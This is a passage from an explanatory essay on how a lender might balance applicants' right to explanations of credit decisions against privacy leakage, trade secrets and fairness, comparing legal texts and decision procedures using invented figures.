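The Court of Justice had obvious third-party data in mind, such as the list of other people's scores. Statistical leakage is harder to fit into the judgment. Ruth's explanation may contain no facts about Karl, even though the interface that produced it helps an attacker work out that he was a customer. The judgment refers to information that is likely to infringe other people's rights, "in particular" where it contains their data or trade secrets. That wording leaves room for leakage through inference, but the Court didn't decide whether it counts.

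If the lender relied on this argument, a judge would first need to know whose explanation creates the risk. The membership attacks described earlier mostly work by requesting an explanation of the target's own record, so someone attacking Karl would submit his details, not Ruth's. Her letter by itself would normally reveal almost nothing about him, which makes his privacy a weak reason for withholding it. The argument would be much stronger if her letter included the records of influential customers, or if its counterfactual copied a real customer's record.

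Copying raises the opposite problem, because the harm builds up over many requests. A rival learns very little about a neural network from one counterfactual, but forty might be enough to make a good copy if the service otherwise shows only decisions. A judge who looked only at Ruth's letter would see no serious danger to the trade secret, and the next judge could reach the same conclusion about the next letter. The lender would have to show what all the explanations reveal together and how easily one person could collect them. If the lender used a logistic model that returns exact gradients, a single explanation would reveal every weight, so its objection would be strong from the first request.

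The judge would then need figures that a non-specialist can interpret. "The attack is 60% accurate" is nearly useless. Useful evidence would cover:

- the attacker's starting point, including what they already know and how they would get the explanation;
- the attack's success with and without the explanation, with everything else the same;
- the number of people it could identify, and how often it would be wrong about them;
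- the uncertainty in those figures, and whether an independent tester got similar ones;
- the leakage from a less revealing explanation, and what the applicant would lose by receiving it.

The third item can change what a test result means. The same attack can be right about most of the people it flags or wrong about nearly all of them, depending on how many past customers are on the attacker's list, as in the earlier example. A judge would need evidence about which list a real attacker is likely to have.

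The last item matters because the CJEU prefers, where possible, ways of providing information that don't infringe other people's rights. Suppose exact Shapley values let a stranger estimate an applicant's debts to within 5% in 85% of cases, whereas ranked reasons allow this in 10%, the same as with no explanation. If applicants understand the ranked reasons equally well, the lender can easily justify leaving the numbers out. If they don't, the judge has a real conflict to weigh. (In this example, the person at risk is the applicant herself, and the lender should be cautious about withholding Ruth's own information for her protection when she has asked for it.)

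Even with all this evidence, the judge would have no official threshold to apply. The judgment requires proportionality but doesn't specify how many past customers an attacker may identify, or with what confidence, before an applicant's right to an explanation must be restricted. If an authority treated any measurable leakage as an infringement, the right would be nearly worthless, because almost any model output reveals something. But ignoring leakage unless a letter names another person would leave Karl unprotected.

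### The texts compared

None of these texts requires the lender to give applicants exact feature attributions. They differ mainly in what the lender may withhold and who decides whether the lender was right to withhold it.

| Text | What the lender must explain | To whom | What it may withhold | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework (voluntary) | No fixed content; descriptions should suit the reader's role and knowledge | Users, operators and overseers | No fixed list | The lender |
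| UK law and guidance | Information about the decision; trade-offs in the impact assessment | The applicant; the regulator for the assessment if a high risk remains | Depends on the balance; new guidance not yet final | The lender first, then the regulator |
| EU AI Act | How to interpret the score; the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Staff who use the score; the applicant | What exceptions in other EU or national law allow | The lender balances the technical requirements, under a regulator's supervision |
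| US Regulation B | Specific, principal reasons for refusal | The refused applicant | How or why each factor counted | The lender first, then regulators and courts |
| California's rules | The system's purpose and logic, and how its output affected the decision | The person who asks, after an identity check | Trade secrets; information that would weaken security, fraud prevention or physical safety | The lender first; the agency can investigate |
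| GDPR after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | The procedure and principles actually applied, and which data the lender used | The applicant who asks | Trade secrets and other people's data, as far as the balance allows | The data protection authority or a court |

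## Choosing between the aims and recording the choice

Suppose the lender has narrowed its plans to three options. All the figures are invented. The accuracy figures are for recent immigrants, the smaller group that private training tends to harm. The last column comes from Test 1.

| Option | Accuracy for the smaller group | Past customers identified at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| A: exact Shapley values | 80% | 5% |
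| B: ranked reasons and one counterfactual | 80% | 2% |
| C: the same explanations as B, plus private training | 74% | 1.1% |

A is no better than B on either measure, so the lender has little reason to put exact values in its letters. The choice between B and C is harder and depends on the lender's decision rule. C makes past customers slightly more difficult to identify, but it is six points less accurate for recent immigrants.

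### Weighing each case

Under case-by-case balancing, the lender looks at who gains and who loses, and judges which matters more. Converting percentages into numbers of people helps. If 1,000 recent immigrants apply in a year, C would produce about 60 more wrong decisions than B. If somebody ran the attack on all 50,000 past customers, they could identify about 450 more people under B than under C. But the extra wrong decisions under C are nearly certain, while the extra exposures under B would happen only if somebody attacked.

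The lender could also give each option a weighted score. *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues, 2024) compares this approach with four others. C would then score higher than B only if the lender valued a one-point reduction in leakage more than 6.7 points of accuracy (6 ÷ 0.9). The calculation makes that judgement explicit, but someone still has to choose the weights.

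Medical ethics has a more disciplined way of balancing aims, in which one aim can override another only when six conditions are met. The table shows how they apply to choosing B over A.

| Condition | The lender's answer |
|---|---|
| The favoured aim has the stronger justification | Exact values expose people, and few applicants can use them |
| Overriding the other aim is likely to work | The share of members identified falls from 5% to 2% |
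| No morally better alternative exists | Identity checks keep strangers out, but a leaked letter with exact values would still reveal Ruth's debts |
| The infringement is as small as possible | Ruth still gets her main reasons and a route to approval |
| The lender limits the bad effects | An auditor gets the exact values and checks the letters against them |
| The lender treats those affected impartially | Every refused applicant gets the same kind of letter |

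Two careful teams could accept all six conditions and still disagree about B and C. One might compare total harm and choose C, because it spares 450 people a possible exposure. The other might give priority to the worst-off and choose B, because an immigrant whom the lender wrongly refuses may have nowhere else to borrow. Sanderson and colleagues consider this reliance on the developers' judgement a weakness. A lender in a hurry could also find a justification for whichever option is cheapest.

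Supporters of balancing can reply that a fixed rule needs judgement too, and that the people who write it know less about the case. EU law also requires balancing when a company and an applicant dispute what an explanation may reveal.

### Setting a minimum for every aim

The lender can limit its discretion by setting a minimum for every aim before it sees any results. It then discards the options that miss a minimum and picks the best of the rest. *FAIRPLAI* (Sanchez, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a procedure. Stakeholders choose a fairness measure, the largest gap they will accept between groups, a limit on ε and a minimum for accuracy. Software removes the models that miss the fairness or privacy limits and looks for the most accurate one left.

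This approach is attractive because a large gain on one aim can't make up for a severe failure on another. People who work with financial AI seem to think similarly. Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025), in *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, asked 20 finance professionals to rank accuracy, compliance, ease of understanding, cost and speed. The interviewees generally treated accuracy and compliance as conditions a system must meet before the other criteria matter. Some ranked compliance low only because they took it for granted, so the rankings alone would be misleading. The study is small and mostly European, and privacy came up only as part of compliance.

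A minimum can rule out an option that barely misses it. With a minimum of 78% for accuracy, an option with 77.9% accuracy and 1.1% leakage would fail, although many people might prefer it to B. The minimum can also be arbitrary, and the best way to address this is to derive it from the harm it is meant to prevent. Suppose the lender allows an attack to find at most 3% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. On a list where half the people are past customers, up to 75% of the people the attack flags would then be past customers. If that seems too high, the limit should be lower. For accuracy, the lender could start from how often its loan officers were right about the same group before it had a network.

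The explanation must also meet a minimum standard. A letter without any reasons might match B's 80% accuracy and reduce leakage to 1.2%, below B's level, but it would break the law and leave Ruth with nothing to contest.

### Fixing an order of priority

Cresswell recommends that developers, users and the people a model will judge jointly rank the aims before development starts. The team uses this ranking to settle any later conflicts. Staff can't reorder the aims once they know which option is cheapest, and outsiders can predict what the organisation will do. This works well where one aim clearly comes first, such as patient safety in healthcare.

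If a fixed order is followed strictly, even a tiny gain on the first aim outweighs any loss on the second. If the lender puts privacy first, it must choose C over B, and it must choose an option with 1.0% leakage and 55% accuracy over C. If it puts accuracy first, A and B tie on accuracy, so it must choose B because B leaks less.

The lender can avoid absurd results by treating differences within the margin of error as ties and applying the order only to options that meet every minimum. Cresswell recommends following the order less strictly, by also considering how likely and how severe each conflict is and accepting small harms to one aim in exchange for larger benefits to another.

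A more basic objection is that pursuing several aims at once could make the model too inaccurate to be worth using. Cresswell replies that even the most accurate model is useless if the law prohibits its use. That justifies meeting legal duties, but the lender still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for protections the law doesn't require.

### Publishing the trade-off curve

These rules help the lender choose among options already proposed. It can look for new ones through joint optimisation, by training many networks with different values of ε, caps and explanation settings. It keeps only those where improving one aim would make another worse. Researchers call this set the Pareto frontier and often draw it as a curve. It might include a network between B and C, with 78.5% accuracy and 1.4% leakage.

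Publishing the curve lets outsiders see what the lender gave up. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that public oversight is often about whether an alternative model could be similarly accurate and do less harm to a protected group, and rarely about one fixed model. A lender that tested only one network can't show whether such an alternative exists.

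Someone still has to choose a point on the curve, and the result may depend on who chooses first. Yaghini, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, simulated a fairness regulator, a privacy regulator and a model builder who wants accuracy, all using the same curve. The regulators set limits, the builder picks a model, and the regulators can fine the builder in proportion to any violation.

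Without fines, the builder broke the fairness limit or the privacy limit in all four versions of the game. Letting the builder move first made its models about five percentage points more accurate but raised ε by 4 on average. That is a large increase, because an attacker who starts out 50% sure of a guess can become 73% sure at an ε of 1 and 99% sure at an ε of 5. Heavier fines didn't always help, and very large ones sometimes led to slightly weaker privacy.

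The players were simulated, and the tasks were classifying faces and handwritten digits. Yaghini and colleagues also found that the curve differs from task to task, so advice based on one task may not suit another. But the order of moves probably matters inside a company too. If the lender's engineers finish a network before anyone sets limits, those limits may end up close to what the network already achieves.

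Like tuning, the search adds to the privacy loss, and the lender still needs a way to choose a point on the curve. *FAIRPLAI* combines the two ideas by drawing the curve first and then applying the stakeholders' minimums to it.

### Giving different people different explanations

Some of the conflict disappears if the lender gives different audiences different explanations. Evite and colleagues interviewed someone who certifies AI systems. End users of those systems get a short answer, such as that their balance is too low, while auditors and developers get more technical detail. Another interviewee showed Shapley charts to a bank's business staff, then had to rewrite the results in familiar terms because the staff couldn't understand the charts.

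*Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Douglas and Lu, 2023) suggests matching the amount of detail to how far the organisation trusts the recipient. Where the organisation can't publish details, a trusted auditor can review them. The lender could therefore give Ruth the explanation in option B and an auditor the exact values in option A.

The objection to tailoring explanations is that the person with the most at stake gets the least information. The lender could also use security as an excuse for hiding mistakes. To answer these concerns, the lender has to make Ruth's letter true and detailed enough for her to contest the refusal, and let an independent auditor compare the letter with the full report. Even then, tailoring explanations can't settle the choice between B and C, because it doesn't restore the six points of accuracy.

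### Using a simpler model, or none

A short decision tree needs no separate explanation software, so there is no risk of such software misrepresenting how the model reached a decision. Some banks may have little choice but to use interpretable models. Two interviewees from the same bank told Evite and colleagues that European supervisors don't allow neural networks in decision-making, though this is their account and not a legal analysis.

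Simplifying a model can harm the groups it is meant to help. Ferry and colleagues describe a proof that treats simplification as merging sets of applicants that the model used to score separately. If the merging ignores group membership, then except in trivial cases, some more complicated model is both more accurate and fairer between groups.

The proof shows that a better complicated model exists, but the lender may not have built it. In practice, a simple model can also sacrifice little performance. Evite and colleagues cite work by Dessain and colleagues in which some readable financial models performed very well. The lender should train a simple model and compare the results, taking into account that publishing the simple model's rules would reveal the whole model.

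Not deploying a model is the right choice if every version would do serious harm and the existing process does less harm. But when an organisation decides against a useful system, people miss out on its benefits. One interviewee described an opaque credit model that helped a bank expand its credit-card base by 40%, which suggests some customers would otherwise have gone without a card.

The public may still prefer to have people make these decisions. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues surveyed 777 people in the United States about mortgages, hiring, medical insurance and prison sentences (*People can change, and patterns can be broken*, 2026). Participants significantly preferred human decisions in three of the four scenarios because they valued human judgement and attention to context, though they also worried about human bias. The lender should therefore compare its network's decisions with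 those its loan officers make, not with those of an ideal loan officer.

### The lender's decision

The lender chooses minimum requirements as its main rule. Before testing, it requires that accuracy be at least 78% for every group and that an attack identify no more than 3% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. A fails on privacy and C fails on accuracy, so only B passes.

B passes on its estimated accuracy of 80%, but if the lender tested 1,000 recent immigrants, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 77.5% to 82.5%, so the true figure could be below the minimum. Ruling that out would take about 1,500 people, but the lender has records on only about 1,000. It therefore has to decide beforehand whether the minimum applies to the estimate or to the lower end of the interval. It chooses the estimate and commits to testing again as more records arrive. C's interval runs from about 71%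 to 77%, so C fails either way.

The lender adopts B. Refused applicants get ranked reasons and one counterfactual, and an auditor gets the exact Shapley values. The lender explains only real decisions about people whose identity it has checked.

### When no option passes

Now suppose a hospital has the same three options and test results for a model that predicts which patients will need urgent care. The hospital trained the model only on people with one disease, so identifying someone as a member of the training data reveals their diagnosis. The hospital keeps the 78% minimum for accuracy but sets the limit on members identified at 1.5%. A and B now exceed that limit, and C is still too inaccurate for the smaller group, so no option passes.

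The hospital could collect more data. Private training lowered accuracy for the smaller group by six points. If that loss shrank in inverse proportion to the number of records, as in the proof by Mangold and colleagues mentioned earlier, doubling the records would bring C to 77% and tripling them would bring it to 78%. These figures are only a rough guide. Collecting that many records could take many years for a rare disease, and it would require sensitive data from more people.

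Restricting the explanations may be quicker. Suppose predictions alone let an attacker identify 1.3% of members, and adding ranked reasons without the counterfactual raises this to 1.4%. The hospital could then drop the counterfactual and pass. Patients might not lose much if the counterfactual only told them that being younger would lower their risk. But if predictions alone let the attacker identify 1.6% of members, no change to the explanations would be enough.

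The hospital could also try a readable model, or private training with a slightly higher ε, which could fall between B and C. If it tries 30 versions, one may pass by luck, so it should test the version it chooses on patients whose data it hasn't used before.

If none of this works, the hospital could limit which patients it uses the model for. Sanderson, Douglas and Lu note that developers of medical systems may need to restrict a system to one ethnic group when they lack good data on others. The hospital could use C for the majority and leave the smaller group's cases to doctors. This avoids bad predictions for the smaller group but may give them slower care. If the hospital still trained the model on their records, those patients would also bear some of the privacy risk without benefiting.

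Otherwise, the hospital shouldn't deploy the model. New evidence about what attackers can do could justify changing a limit, but wanting an option to pass does not. The hospital will be tempted to raise the limit from 1.5% to 2% to let B pass, so the people who set the limit should have to approve any change and explain it in writing.

### Who sets the minimums

Engineers know what is achievable, but if they set the minimums, they may choose whatever levels their network already reaches. Under Sanderson and colleagues' division of the work, governments and regulators set general standards, the organisation makes policies for its own kind of system, and the engineers apply them to the case. *SCITUS* (2026), a framework for Canadian organisations, refers conflicts between fairness and performance to a governance committee, which considers measured trade-offs and the effects on stakeholders.

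A committee of managers may still include nobody whom its decision could harm. At the lender, past customers risk having their data exposed, recent immigrants bear any loss of accuracy, and refused applicants get less detailed reasons. The professionals whom Evite and colleagues interviewed worked in finance or for its suppliers, so their priorities can't stand in for Ruth's or Karl's.

General surveys of the public can't settle the matter either. Bosri and colleagues asked people to choose between systems with different trade-offs. In the hiring scenario, these ranged from a system that strongly favoured brunettes but was otherwise correct to one that favoured nobody but was highly inaccurate, with hair colour standing in for any kind of bias. Preferences depended heavily on the setting, so the lender can't take its limits from a survey about hiring. Bosri and colleagues also didn't ask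 people to choose between explanations and privacy, which is the lender's main conflict.

The lender could instead pay separate small panels of past customers, refused applicants and recent immigrants to review the proposed minimums. It probably has no list of recent immigrants, so it might recruit them through community organisations. A single vote across all the panels would work badly, because a group that makes up 2% of customers would be outvoted. Each panel should be able to refer the minimum that protects it to an outside reviewer, who must reply in writing. Giving each panel a veto would go too far, because past customers could demand zero leakage and refused applicants could demand every detail.

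The panels need to know what the numbers mean. *FAIRPLAI* translates verbal descriptions into numerical limits, with "moderate" privacy corresponding to an ε between 1 and 3. An attacker who was 50% sure that a person's record was in the data could then become up to 73% sure at ε = 1, or 95% sure at ε = 3. Karl might not call that moderate, so the lender should show him the percentages instead of the label.

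There is little evidence that such procedures lead to better decisions. In *A Governance-Oriented Framework for Balancing Explainability and Privacy in AI-Based Decision Systems*, Girotto Vargas and Dias Canedo (2026) asked public administration professionals in Brazil to assess one. The professionals found it useful but in need of refinement. The lender can learn from this what experts think of the framework, but not whether it protects anyone.

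### What the record must contain

Sanchez and colleagues call their record a "selection contract". It contains the chosen limits, the models that met them, the final model and the reasons for choosing it. The lender must also record who disagreed and when the decision stops being valid, because an auditor must be able to see both. The record might look like this, again with invented entries.

| Item | The lender's entry |
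|---|---|
| Options tested | A, B and C; a decision tree, which reached only 76% for recent immigrants; decisions by loan officers alone |
| Minimums | 78% accuracy for every group; at most 3% of members identified; the board set both on 3 March, and testing began on 20 March |
| Results by group, for B | Accuracy of 80% for recent immigrants (interval 77.5% to 82.5%) and 86% for everyone else; 2% of members identified overall and 2.6% among people with unusual records |
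| What the tests covered | The attacks used, the attacker's knowledge and number of queries, and the routes left untested |
| Reasons | Only B met both minimums; answers to the six conditions attached |
| Dissent | The privacy officer wanted a limit of 1.5%; the panel of recent immigrants wanted the accuracy minimum to apply to the lower end of the interval |
| Owner | The head of credit risk, who can switch off the network or its explanations |
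| Events that reopen the decision | Retraining; a new feature or type of explanation; a stronger published attack; a leak; a group falling below a minimum; a change in the law; in any case, 12 months |

If a new attack later doubles the leakage, the entry on dissent will show the board that somebody argued for a stricter limit and why. The owner should be one named person, because a committee may take weeks to stop a system that is doing harm.

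Some signs of a bad record are visible without any technical knowledge:

- Each team signed off separately, and nobody tested the finished system. The privacy team may have approved a network trained with DP-SGD, while the fairness team measured the ordinary network and the explanation team tested letters from an older version. All three reports could be accurate and still say nothing reliable about the system that refused Ruth.
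- The minimums have a later date than the results, or match them suspiciously well.
- The record gives only averages, or leaves out how many people were in each group.
- The rejected options are ones that nobody would have chosen, such as publishing every customer's file.
- The decision made some people worse off, but the record contains no objection from them or anyone else.
- The lender promises to review the decision "as needed", without naming an event or a date.

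An auditor can also pick one figure, such as the 2% for option B, and ask the lender to reproduce it on the network now in use. If the lender can't say which version of the network, which explanations and which attack produced the number, the record doesn't support the decision.
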